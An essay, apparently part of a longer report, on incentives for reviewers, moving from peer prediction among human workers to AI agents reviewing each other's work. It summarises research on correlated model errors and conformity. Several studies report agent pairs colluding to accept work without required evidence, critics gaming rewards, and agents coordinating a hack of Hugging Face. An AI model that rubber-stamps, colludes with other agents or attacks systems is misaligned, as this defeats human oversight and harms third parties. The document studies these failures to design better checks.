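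The contract also requires accurate workers. Bohren and Kravitz allow for honest mistakes, and find that the firm should respond by duplicating fewer images rather than by giving out smaller jobs. But they assume that a worker who looks is right more often than one who always gives the most common answer. The glove reviewers are right only 80% of the time, while someone who always says "good" is right 90% of the time. Two honest reviewers agree on 68% of items, but a reviewer who always says "good" agrees with an honest one on 74%. Paying for matches would therefore reward reviewers for not looking, however large the job. This kind of work needs either a payment rule that corrects for chance agreement or an expert.

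### Experiments with people

Gao and colleagues describe the experimental record as mixed. One favourable study, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012), surveyed more than 2,000 academic psychologists about their own misconduct. The researchers promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice, and told a randomly chosen group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the Bayesian truth serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6%. The difference was small for several milder practices.

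Few people would falsely confess to fraud, so the higher figures are probably more honest. But the respondents already knew the answers, so they had no work to skip. They also heard that honesty would be rewarded, and they may have responded to that message rather than to the scoring formula.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested a variety of social and financial incentives in a setting closer to quality control. More than 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk answered questions about the content of a website. Most of the incentives had weak effects, but workers were more accurate when their pay gave them a reason to think about how others would answer. Both the Bayesian truth serum and a simpler threat to penalise disagreement with other workers did this, so the result doesn't show that the more elaborate formula was necessary.

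The least favourable result comes from *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), in which online players repeatedly received a private signal and were asked to report it. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports under peer prediction, whereas most consistently told the truth without it. Observing the signal took no effort, so the experiment doesn't show that flat pay would make people inspect gloves. But it suggests that paying people to match each other can lead those who would have reported honestly to look for the best way to match instead.

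Since Prelec's paper, researchers have proposed many more mechanisms of this kind. Lehmann (2024) reviews them and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. Combining spot checks with flat pay is about as simple as such a scheme can be. Wright and two colleagues used this combination for peer grading, with teaching assistants as the experts, and Gao and colleagues report that it worked well over three years of a large class. This is practical evidence for the simpler scheme, but not a direct comparison with peer prediction.

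## How well do AI systems review one another without shared incentives?

Payment rules such as peer prediction assume that the reviewer wants the money. An AI system has no use for a wage, so when one system reviews another, the incentive has to be something else. It can be a training reward, where developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It can also be text that an operator gives the model while it works, such as an instruction or a target score.

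Telling a language model that it will earn £100 for every fault it finds may change what it does, even though it receives no money, because training has shaped how it responds to such statements. A shared incentive would tie the reviewer's training reward, or the score in its instructions, to the success of the work it reviews. Without that tie, the reviewer does what its training and instructions make likely.

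AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, are often reluctant to contradict each other, and researchers disagree about how much of this comes from rewards. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes it largely to training on human feedback, which tends to penalise confrontational answers. But in *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models, which haven't had that training, gave up right answers for other agents' wrong ones much as the finished versions did. Across the four model families they tested, the later training reduced the problem somewhat. If this workshop result holds up, a better reward may not be enough to remove the problem.

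### What carries over from the workplace

An AI reviewer can observe work even more cheaply than a colleague at the next bench can. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents read case files and write decisions, rulings or reports about 12,400 times for roughly $3,000 in model fees, or about 24 cents a case. An AI reviewer also has the relevant skills, since a model that can write a program can usually read one.

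An AI reviewer doesn't share a human peer's motives for catching faults, because it loses nothing when one gets through. An operator can record its misses and replace it, but the prospect of replacement won't make it more careful unless training or an instruction has given it that tendency. The men at the Hawthorne Works kept quiet about each other's loose joints because they had to share a room, but an AI reviewer doesn't have that reason to stay silent.

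The closest human parallel is probably the Mechanical Turk workers whom Horton paid to judge strangers' labels. They often rejected poor work even though it did them no harm. An appointed reviewer may therefore not need a stake to report an obvious fault. It is harder to know how many faults an AI reviewer notices.

### More code, and less human review

Employers already depend on how well AI systems review one another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the shared code. The target measured only the number of merged pull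 requests, so their quality depended on the reviewers.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, mostly with the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

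He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell six points. Developers later reverted, or undid, a slightly smaller share of changes. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out some loss of quality.

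That caution is justified because the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the reviewers who decide on merging have changed. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change, so reverts don't capture security holes that nobody has found or code that will be hard to modify next year. The number of reverts can also rise while their share of pull requests falls. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold.

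The study measures how much code the AI reviewers covered, not how well they reviewed it. Assuming faults were spread evenly, reviewers with 84% coverage would have caught 42% of all faults if they noticed half of those in the changes they read, but only about 8% if they noticed a tenth. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers, so the best evidence about their accuracy comes from other kinds of work.

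### Twelve models grade each other

In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (January 2026) had twelve language models set questions, answer them and grade one another's answers. Six of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini), Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The others were Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek Chat, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro.

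Each of the twelve models wrote 35 questions, and every model answered all 420. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 10. A model's peer score is the average of the scores the other eleven gave it. The main results come from a version in which the judges saw the answers in random order, without the models' names.

To find out whether peer scores reflect correctness, Margalit and colleagues also ran the procedure on two sets of questions with known answers.

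| Comparison with true accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Peer scores, 264 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.904 |
| Self-scores, the same questions | 0.538 |
| Peer scores, 611 mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.873 |

On TruthfulQA, peer scores have a correlation of 0.904 with accuracy, which means they account for about 82% of the variation in accuracy between models (0.904 squared). Self-scores account for 29%. These figures could overstate how well the method works, because there were only twelve models and they may have seen these public questions during training, but the advantage of peer scores over self-scores is still large.

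The models had no stake in one another's answers, but they were in a sense competing, since a model could have improved its own rank by marking its rivals down. People did this when Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm offered them a prize. Margalit and colleagues describe their models as "prompted evaluators rather than strategic optimizers", and nobody had trained or told them to win. Training a model to climb such a ranking would give it an incentive to mark its rivals down.

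### Names, positions and strict judges

Most models gave their own answers higher marks than their peers did, although a few were neutral or harsher on themselves. The higher marks may reflect general leniency rather than favouritism. A model that gives every answer a 9 will also give its own a 9, while stricter peers may give it an 8. Even when names are hidden, a model may recognise its own style.

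Showing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others. When answers appeared in a fixed order, the first model scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order, and the largest drop among later models was 0.16 points. However, each model always had the same position in the fixed order, so Margalit and colleagues don't claim that going first caused the increase.

The judges also differed in severity, and the models with the highest peer scores tended to be the strictest. This matters little if every judge grades every answer, because a harsh judge lowers everyone's average. Adjusting for severity left the top five in the same order and moved no model by more than two places. Severity would matter a good deal in a company where each piece of work gets a single reviewer, because a program that scored 6 from a strict model might be better than one that scored 7 from a lenient one.

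Ranking models is also easier than finding faults in their work. Suppose one model writes 5 faulty programs in a hundred, another writes 20, and a reviewer notices only 40% of the faulty programs. It will find 2 in the first batch and 8 in the second, which ranks the models correctly but misses 15 of the 25 faulty programs.

Results for individual answers were weaker. One of the researchers graded a sample by hand, and across 540 answers, those grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the average peer scores. The human grades may account for some of the disagreement, because they came from one person and many of the questions had no definite answer. Pairs of AI judges agreed with each other slightly more closely, with an average correlation of 0.61, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because judges can make the same mistake.

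### Faults that a reviewer is likely to share

Suppose a company tests an AI reviewer on 1,000 known faults in code from many sources, and it misses 200, or 20%. It misses 60 of the 100 faults that came from models in its own family, but only 140 of the other 900, or about 16%.

The company then uses this reviewer on code that the same model family wrote. Of 1,000 changes, 100 are faulty. The manager expects the reviewer to miss 20 of them, but it misses 60. The test result was accurate for the mix of faults in the test, but this code has a different mix.

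Adding a second reviewer helps only if it misses different faults.

| Second reviewer | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Same family, with exactly the same misses | 60 |
| Same family, with unrelated misses | 36 |
| Different family, with unrelated misses | about 9 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because different companies' models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

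On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same underlying design did so about 8 points more often. Accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. An operator who picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less independence than he would expect from their different names.

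Some of this agreement comes from the questions. Human test-takers also fall for tempting wrong answers, so random choice is a low standard for comparison. The cause makes little difference to an operator, because an error that seems right to both the author and the reviewer gets through review either way.

Newer measurements show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but an operator who doesn't know the law can't tell which one.

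The choice of models can make a large difference, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had pairs of models answer difficult science questions several times each. It measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. In four example pairs, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. The measure depends partly on how often both models are wrong, so a low figure doesn't always mean their errors are unrelated.

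### Self-preference without favouritism

Shared mistakes can make an AI reviewer look biased towards models from the same company. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company.

Suppose a judge gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong. A weaker model gets those 20 and another 20 wrong, and on 12 of the shared errors it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. Its true score is 60, but the judge gives it 72. A perfect model would get only 80, because the judge would mark its answers wrong on the 20 questions the judge got wrong.

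This result can occur even when a judge doesn't favor models from its own company, so hiding which model wrote an answer won't correct it. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to calibrate each combination of judge and model separately. For code review, that would mean planting the kinds of faults that each coding model makes and counting how many each reviewer finds.

Margalit and colleagues' experiment with twelve models produced a small example of a widely shared mistake, in which eleven answers in the hand-graded sample accepted a false premise about a conference. A reviewer that would have made the same mistake has no basis for flagging it.

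### When reviewers talk to each other

Letting reviewers discuss their findings should help if one has seen something the others missed, but it can also spread a mistake. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, tested six small open models, two Llama and four Qwen. A simulated user claimed that a wrong answer to a question was right. Each model judged whether the claim was correct, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own, for five rounds in all.

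Accuracy fell during the discussion. The small Llama models were among the most easily influenced, and they also influenced the others a good deal.

The researchers then gave each model a ranking of how readily the others deferred to users. They built the ranking by asking each model a question neutrally, then checking whether it endorsed a user's different, wrong answer. The final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often with the ranking than without it. The ranking can be made without knowing how good a model's answers are, which makes it attractive where quality is hard to observe.

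But the user in this experiment was always wrong, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Random rankings helped less than real ones, which suggests that the models used the information and didn't just become more suspicious. Even so, the gain might be smaller if users were sometimes right. Kasprova and colleagues also distinguish deference to a user from conformity to other agents. They measured deference to the user as it spread through a group.

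Research on conformity among agents is closer to the case of peer review. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines conformity as changing a response to match others "without independent reasoning", which distinguishes it from being persuaded by a good argument. *The Cost of Consensus* studied debates among copies of a single model and found that unguided discussion made their reasoning worse, and that a copy correcting its own work alone did better. Copies of one model can add little to each other's work because they have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes.

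A simple precaution is to collect each reviewer's findings before it sees anyone else's. Maskelyne kept the human computers who worked on his almanac apart to stop them from copying, and an operator can separate AI reviewers at no cost.

### How a senior agent uses its subordinates' reports

In many AI systems, several agents report to a senior agent, which makes the decision or writes the final answer. Xie and colleagues tested whether senior agents examine these reports or merely add them up. They used eight models: Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, two versions of GLM-5.3 (standard and Flash) and three of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra).

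In one task, the senior agents decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. They had the paper, the authors' reply and four reviews. Three reviews were vague and opposed the real conference's decision, while the fourth cited details from the paper and supported that decision. The senior agents sided with the vague majority 48% of the time.

When the same models saw only the paper, they disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points. The effect ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 to 47 points for GLM-5.3, and removing the numerical scores from the reviews barely changed it. In a smaller test, four of the models sided with the vague reviewers 28% of the time when those reviewers outnumbered the other side two to one, and 62% of the time when the ratio was four to one.

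This makes correlated errors more dangerous. If three reviewers from one model family overlook the same fault, their agreement looks like three independent judgments, although it may provide little more evidence than one.

Xie and colleagues also told the senior agents what their duties were, for example that they should decide independently and not count votes. This changed no reward, but the share siding with the vague majority dropped to 28%, slightly below the 34% who disagreed with the conference when given the same instruction and only the paper. Evidently, an instruction can have some of the effect on an agent that a stake has on a person. As a side effect, when the majority was specific and agreed with the conference, the senior agents followed it 91% of the time instead of 99%.

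A second layer of review made little difference. In this task, one agent wrote a recommendation and another made the final decision using the same documents. The two agreed in 933 of 944 cases. When the second agent was told to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, they still agreed in 891 of 939.

### Errors that a record can settle

Senior agents did much better when they could check a claim against a document. In a second task, Xie and colleagues planted a false procedural fact in one lawyer's argument in real United States Supreme Court cases. The agents then wrote rulings, and the case record they could check contained the correct fact. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error. The true rate may be lower, because human readers confirmed only 5 of the 15 apparent repetitions they examined. However, the agents may have remembered some of these famous cases instead of consulting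 the record.

Most rulings avoided the error without mentioning it. The agents named and corrected it in 9% of rulings, or 25% when they had instructions about their duties. A ruling can be sound without mentioning the error, but then no one learns from it that the lawyer's work was unreliable.

The third task was to write a parliamentary committee's report from witnesses' evidence. Xie and colleagues attached two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted period, to each of two witnesses' main claims. When the senior agents cited such a claim, they left out both limitations 47% of the time, or 33% when the prompt stated their duties. Claude Opus 5 left out both in 20% of citations with either prompt.

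Three people who labelled a sample by hand gave estimates of the overall loss ranging from 14% to 85%, because they disagreed about what counts as keeping a limitation. The improvement from the instruction is more reliable, since it held for two of the three readers and for their majority verdict. The loss is easy to overlook because a report that turns "in a trial of 40 patients" into a general finding reads better than the original, and the recipient can't see what is missing without going back to the evidence.

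### Tracing work back to its evidence

Requiring evidence for each claim as the work proceeds can make such omissions visible. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps two linked records, one of what each agent did and another of which jobs remain and who is responsible for them. An agent can't mark a job as finished unless the system can connect that claim to a recorded action and to evidence that passes a check.

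For instance, if a coding agent reports that its program has passed all the tests, the system looks for a record of the test run and keeps the job open if there isn't one. The system can also move a job to a more suitable agent. It therefore addresses a problem the Fujian factories had, where managers who found a defect didn't know who had made it.

Zhang and colleagues compared this system with one that recorded the same information but didn't intervene. With intervention, final performance was 15.1 percentage points higher in controlled runs and 31.0 points higher with real language models. Process quality rose by 11.5 and 26.4 points, but that score uses the system's own definition of good work, so the gains in final performance are better evidence.

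The method depends on the quality of its checks, because a record of a passed test proves only that somebody ran the test, which might still miss the fault. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the agents cooperate fully and don't act strategically. If an agent gained from having its work accepted, it could learn to produce whatever evidence satisfied the check.

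## What changes when AI systems share rewards with those they review?

An AI reviewer that gains nothing from the success of the system it reviews has no reason to approve a fault it has noticed, but a shared reward can give it one. Whether it does depends on what triggers the reward: the reviewer's approval of the work, later proof that the work was sound, or the accuracy of the reviewer's verdict.

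### Three ways to reward a producer and a reviewer

Suppose developers train one AI system to write programs and another to review them. The producer's programs are faulty 10% of the time when it takes care and 50% of the time when it hurries. Taking care lowers its training reward by 3 points, because the developers deduct points for extra computation. The reviewer can approve a program unread, or give up 1 point of reward to run a check that catches 80% of faults and never rejects sound work.

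The table shows the average rewards under three schemes, with the producer's first and the reviewer's second.

| What earns the reward | Careful, unchecked | Careful, checked | Hurried, unchecked | Hurried, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both get 10 if the reviewer accepts | 7 / 10 | 6.2 / 8.2 | 10 / 10 | 6 / 5 |
| Both get 10 if accepted work proves sound, and lose 20 if it proves faulty | 4 / 7 | 5.6 / 7.6 | −5 / −5 | 3 / 2 |
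| Reviewer gets 10 for a correct verdict, producer gets 10 if the reviewer accepts | 7 / 9 | 6.2 / 8.8 | 10 / 5 | 6 / 8 |

Under the first scheme, the reviewer earns most by approving every program without reading it, whatever the producer does. The producer then earns most by hurrying, and half of the programs that reach the user are faulty. Making checks free wouldn't help, because both systems lose 10 points when the reviewer rejects a program, even if the fault is obvious.

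When the reward depends on how the work turns out, both systems do best if the producer takes care and the reviewer checks. Only 2% of programs then get through with a fault. Without the 20-point loss for approving a faulty program, a rejected program and a faulty one would both be worth nothing, and the reviewer would earn more by approving unread (9 points) than by checking (8 points). To make checking worthwhile, the loss has to exceed 12.5 points in this example, or 125 points if a careful producer gets only one program in a hundred wrong.

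The faults also have to come to light. If only 30% of them ever do, and the rest count as sound work, approving a faulty program earns each system 1 point on average. The reviewer then earns more by approving a program it has found to be faulty than by rejecting it.

Rewarding the reviewer only for its verdict removes that temptation but leads to the same cycle as the inspection game between human colleagues. When the producer is careful, the reviewer earns slightly more by approving programs without reading them. In the mixed equilibrium, the producer hurries on about 6% of programs, the reviewer checks about 94%, and roughly 3% get through with a fault. This scheme also requires someone to check whether the verdict was right.

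### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchains show what happens when automated checkers have money at stake. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central authority to approve entries. The computers' owners, called miners on many blockchains, earn money by adding blocks of new entries. They are supposed to check earlier blocks before building on them, but nobody pays them to do so.

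Checking an ordinary payment takes almost no computation, but an entry on Ethereum can include a program, and checking it means running the program again. In *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer*, Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) showed that an attacker could use demanding programs either to waste miners' computing power or to get them to accept wrong results. They called the miners' predicament the verifier's dilemma. In July 2015, Bitcoin's ledger temporarily split after some miners built on blocks they hadn't fully checked.

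Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) describe the dilemma in *It Takes Two*. If a system deters cheating, no rational producer cheats. Checking then takes work and finds nothing, so a rational verifier reports success without checking. Once all verifiers do this, nothing deters cheating.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) applies a theorem to checking whether somebody has trained an AI model as claimed. If verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking has a cost, then no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the producer is always honest and the verifiers always check. When the producer is certain to be honest, a verifier who reports success without checking submits the same report as one who checked, so they receive the same payment without bearing the cost of checking.

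The size of the problem depends on how much effort checking takes. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) simulated miners' earnings using data on 324,000 Ethereum programs and found that the effect was small at the time but would grow if blocks became larger. Checking AI work can take much more effort. Zhao and colleagues point out that verifying a training run means repeating at least part of it.

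### Planted errors and payments between verifiers

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed an early remedy that rewards verifiers for finding wrong results and penalizes them for false alarms. Like any bounty for defects, a reward of limited size can make cheating rare, but it can't keep verifiers checking once cheating has stopped.

Truebit, a system for running large computations for blockchain users, addressed this problem by producing errors itself. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), it would force a wrong answer in one of every thousand tasks on average and pay a jackpot to verifiers who reported it. Verifiers couldn't predict which tasks would contain these errors, so they had a reason to check every task, even if every producer was honest.

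If a check costs £1, the jackpot must be at least £1,000 for a verifier to break even. A limit on the jackpot therefore limits how expensive a task the system can protect. If Truebit could pay no more than £10,000, nobody would have a financial reason to check a task that cost more than £10 to repeat.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed dropping the forced errors and jackpots. Each participant would instead submit a digital fingerprint of the computation's intermediate steps, mixed with their own secret, and reveal one randomly chosen step. A participant who had copied someone else's answer couldn't produce a valid fingerprint, so a valid one shows that the verifier did the work, which a report of "success" doesn't.

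Planted errors are harder to use when no trusted party can settle whether a verifier's report is right. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined them with peer prediction. Their system plants "flags" at a known rate, and each verifier's payment depends on what the others report about the same item. If the others are honest, a verifier who checks and reports truthfully at least covers her costs on average, while one who doesn't check can't expect to earn anything.

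Standard peer-prediction rules didn't suit this purpose. The logarithmic score depends heavily on the probability of very rare events. When cheating occurs, a forecast that gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance scores −6.9 and a one-in-a-million forecast scores −13.8, but nobody knows which forecast is more accurate. Flags help because the system sets how often they appear. Zhao and colleagues also designed the payments to withstand a limited number of malicious verifiers. They support the scheme with proofs and a numerical example, so it is unclear how well it would work with real verifiers.

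### Peer elicitation games

Researchers have begun to use similar rewards, in the form of scores, to make language models more truthful. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one model answer questions while three others reported whether each answer was right. They criticise an earlier method, the consensus game, for rewarding an answering model and a single reviewer when the two agree. A reviewer that recognises a wrong answer can then score better by calling it right.

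In their own method, the reviewers' rewards depend only on each other's reports. The rule divides the questions into two halves. For each pair of reviewers and each half, it calculates

(both say "right" × both say "wrong") − (only the first says "right" × only the second says "right")

and then multiplies the results for the two halves. Suppose each half has two right answers and two wrong ones. Two accurate reviewers get 2 × 2 − 0, or 4, in each half, and the product is 16. If either of them approves everything, both halves give zero. Empty approval therefore earns nothing, which is an improvement on simple rewards for agreement.

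But a reviewer that reverses every verdict gets −4 in each half, so the product is again 16. Zhao and colleagues rejected the rule for blockchains partly for this reason. Reviewers can also earn 16 by following an irrelevant cue they all notice, such as the length of the answer.

All three reviewers had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Over ten rounds, a procedure raised the probability that each model gave to verdicts that earned more reward, without retraining the models. The table compares the reviewers' majority vote with the best of four other methods.

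| Test | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial. The GPQA result means little, since random guessing among its four options would score about 25%. On MMLU, the two weaker reviewers rose from 42% and 46% to 69%, while the strongest rose from 63% to 68%, so most of the improvement in individual accuracy came from the weaker models. The other methods didn't let the three reviewers adjust to each other, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from the reward formula and how much from pooling what the models knew.

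The experiment also provides little evidence about weak reviewers, because the model that produced the answers was the same size as its reviewers and the same model as one of them. The proof that honesty pays assumes that the reviewers' errors are unrelated once the truth is known. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the models run separately, which prevents copying but not correlated errors.

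### Can a weak model judge a strong one?

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested reviewers that were much weaker than the models they scored. They didn't ask the weak model whether an answer was right. Instead, they measured how much one model's answer helped it predict another's. An answer's score is

ln(probability of the other answer after reading this one) − ln(probability of the other answer without it)

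If the weak model gives the other answer a probability of 1% before reading this one and 4% after, the score is 1.39. If the probability instead falls to 0.5%, the score is −0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer reveals more about what others will say than a misleading one does.

In a training experiment, the researchers made Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct verdicts worked less well, whether the verdicts came from the same small model or from one with 7 billion parameters.

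A weak scorer can be an advantage here because it depends more on the answer it reads, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers. A strong scorer can often predict the other answer from the question alone, so an honest answer adds little. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, its direct verdicts were worse than guessing, while peer prediction worked even when they were more than 100 times its size.

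This advantage doesn't extend to every kind of reviewer. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the scores tracked whether answers were correct.

| Size of the scoring model (parameters) | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

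With the largest scorer, peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers, and asking for a direct verdict worked best. An operator with a capable reviewer would therefore have done better to ask it for a verdict directly. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low, but that doesn't explain why some were negative. Across groups of questions, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

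The most serious weakness is that reviewers and producers can err together. In the training experiment, three of the four models that supplied answers were honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested other mixes. With a scorer of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four models were deceptive. With a scorer of 360 million parameters, honest answers still scored higher at that point, but results were mixed when three models were deceptive.

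The same is likely to happen with honest mistakes. If most models share a misconception, an answer that contains it helps predict the other models' answers. Drawing the models from different families should reduce this danger. In one test that did this, with half of the models deceptive, small scorers still did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues call protection against collusion an open problem.

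### Critics that learn from later results

Developers can reward a reviewer for the improvement it produces when somebody can verify the final result. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic to comment on programs. Another model revised each program in response, and the critic's reward depended on whether the revised program worked when the researchers ran it. This resembles the scheme in the table that rewards sound work, except that a fault leads to a revision instead of a rejection.

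*Critique-RL* (2025) tested three versions of this reward, all based on the quality of the other model's answers, and found that none on its own effectively taught the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some critics became so cautious that they encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone, while others pushed it to change too much.

If 80% of first answers are right, a critic that always advises leaving the answer alone is rewarded 80% of the time without examining anything. *Critique-RL* addresses this by first rewarding the critic directly for judging answers correctly, and only then adding the reward for helpful advice. Both stages need a way to check answers during training, so the method helps where quality is hard to observe only if the critic's skill carries over to work that nobody can check.

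### Two agents that stop asking for evidence

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game in which two AI agents review each other's work and share rewards. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the game to study how reviewing deteriorates over time. In each of ten episodes, both agents complete a task, such as finding a bug in a program, and then accept or reject each other's work. Every correct verdict earns both agents 10 points.

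A rule allows an agent to accept another agent's work only after reading the complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule requires them to reject. Because the agents complete 87% of their tasks correctly, an agent that accepts without evidence earns an average of 8.7 points for its verdict, compared with 1.3 for following the rule.

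The agents learned this from experience. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, no pair accepted without evidence in the first episode, but in the last four episodes both agents did so 97.5% of the time. Typically, an agent rejected sound work, learned that its verdict was wrong, and wrote itself a note to interpret the rule more loosely. Across the ten models Shi and colleagues had tested, both agents accepted without evidence in 14% to 85% of these episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks correctly, but its pairs still accepted without evidence 82% of the time.

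The problem gets worse as the work improves, just as it does for blockchain verifiers. Luo and colleagues calculate the extra penalty for accepting faulty work that would make rejection the better choice, if a correct verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The penalty would have to be about 11 points when 87% of the work is right, and 196 points when 99% is right.

They instead rewarded the evidence behind a verdict. During training, an agent lost a point for accepting without the log and got nothing for rejecting without it. With the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. After 192 training interactions, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents completed about as many tasks correctly as before. A trained agent also followed the rule when its partner was untrained.

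After training, the agents rejected 70% of faulty work, up from 25%, but this doesn't show that they became better at finding faults. In half of the tests the log couldn't arrive, so they rejected nearly everything, sound or faulty. When the full log did arrive, they accepted the work 92% of the time, as often as before. The agents learned to insist on evidence, which is valuable only where a machine can verify that the evidence has arrived.

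Luo and colleagues used the same model for each agent's own work and its reviewing, so training it to review could also change how it worked, a further difficulty with no close human counterpart. When they rewarded only the reviewing, the agents completed 81% of tasks correctly after four rounds of training, compared with 87% when they also rewarded the agents' own work.

### When the reward stops

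In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a shorter version of the game to test whether removing the reward would stop pairs from accepting each other's work without evidence. He saved the histories of 45 pairs that had begun doing this, 15 for each of three models, and continued them under different conditions.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
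| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and a warning | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages show how often both agents accepted without the required log. The reward was evidently needed to start the habit, but memory kept it going. Replacing one agent didn't end the habit while the reward continued, because many newcomers soon learned to accept as well. Cahyono had more success when he removed the cause. He told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The partners accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they could still recognise a fault when they had the evidence.

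Nine of the 45 pairs had begun by openly agreeing to accept each other's work. Outside such games, agents can also use communication to coordinate instead of restraining one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents did this in July 2026, when they organised a hack of the company Hugging Face on a shared message board.

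### More accurate, or only more lenient?

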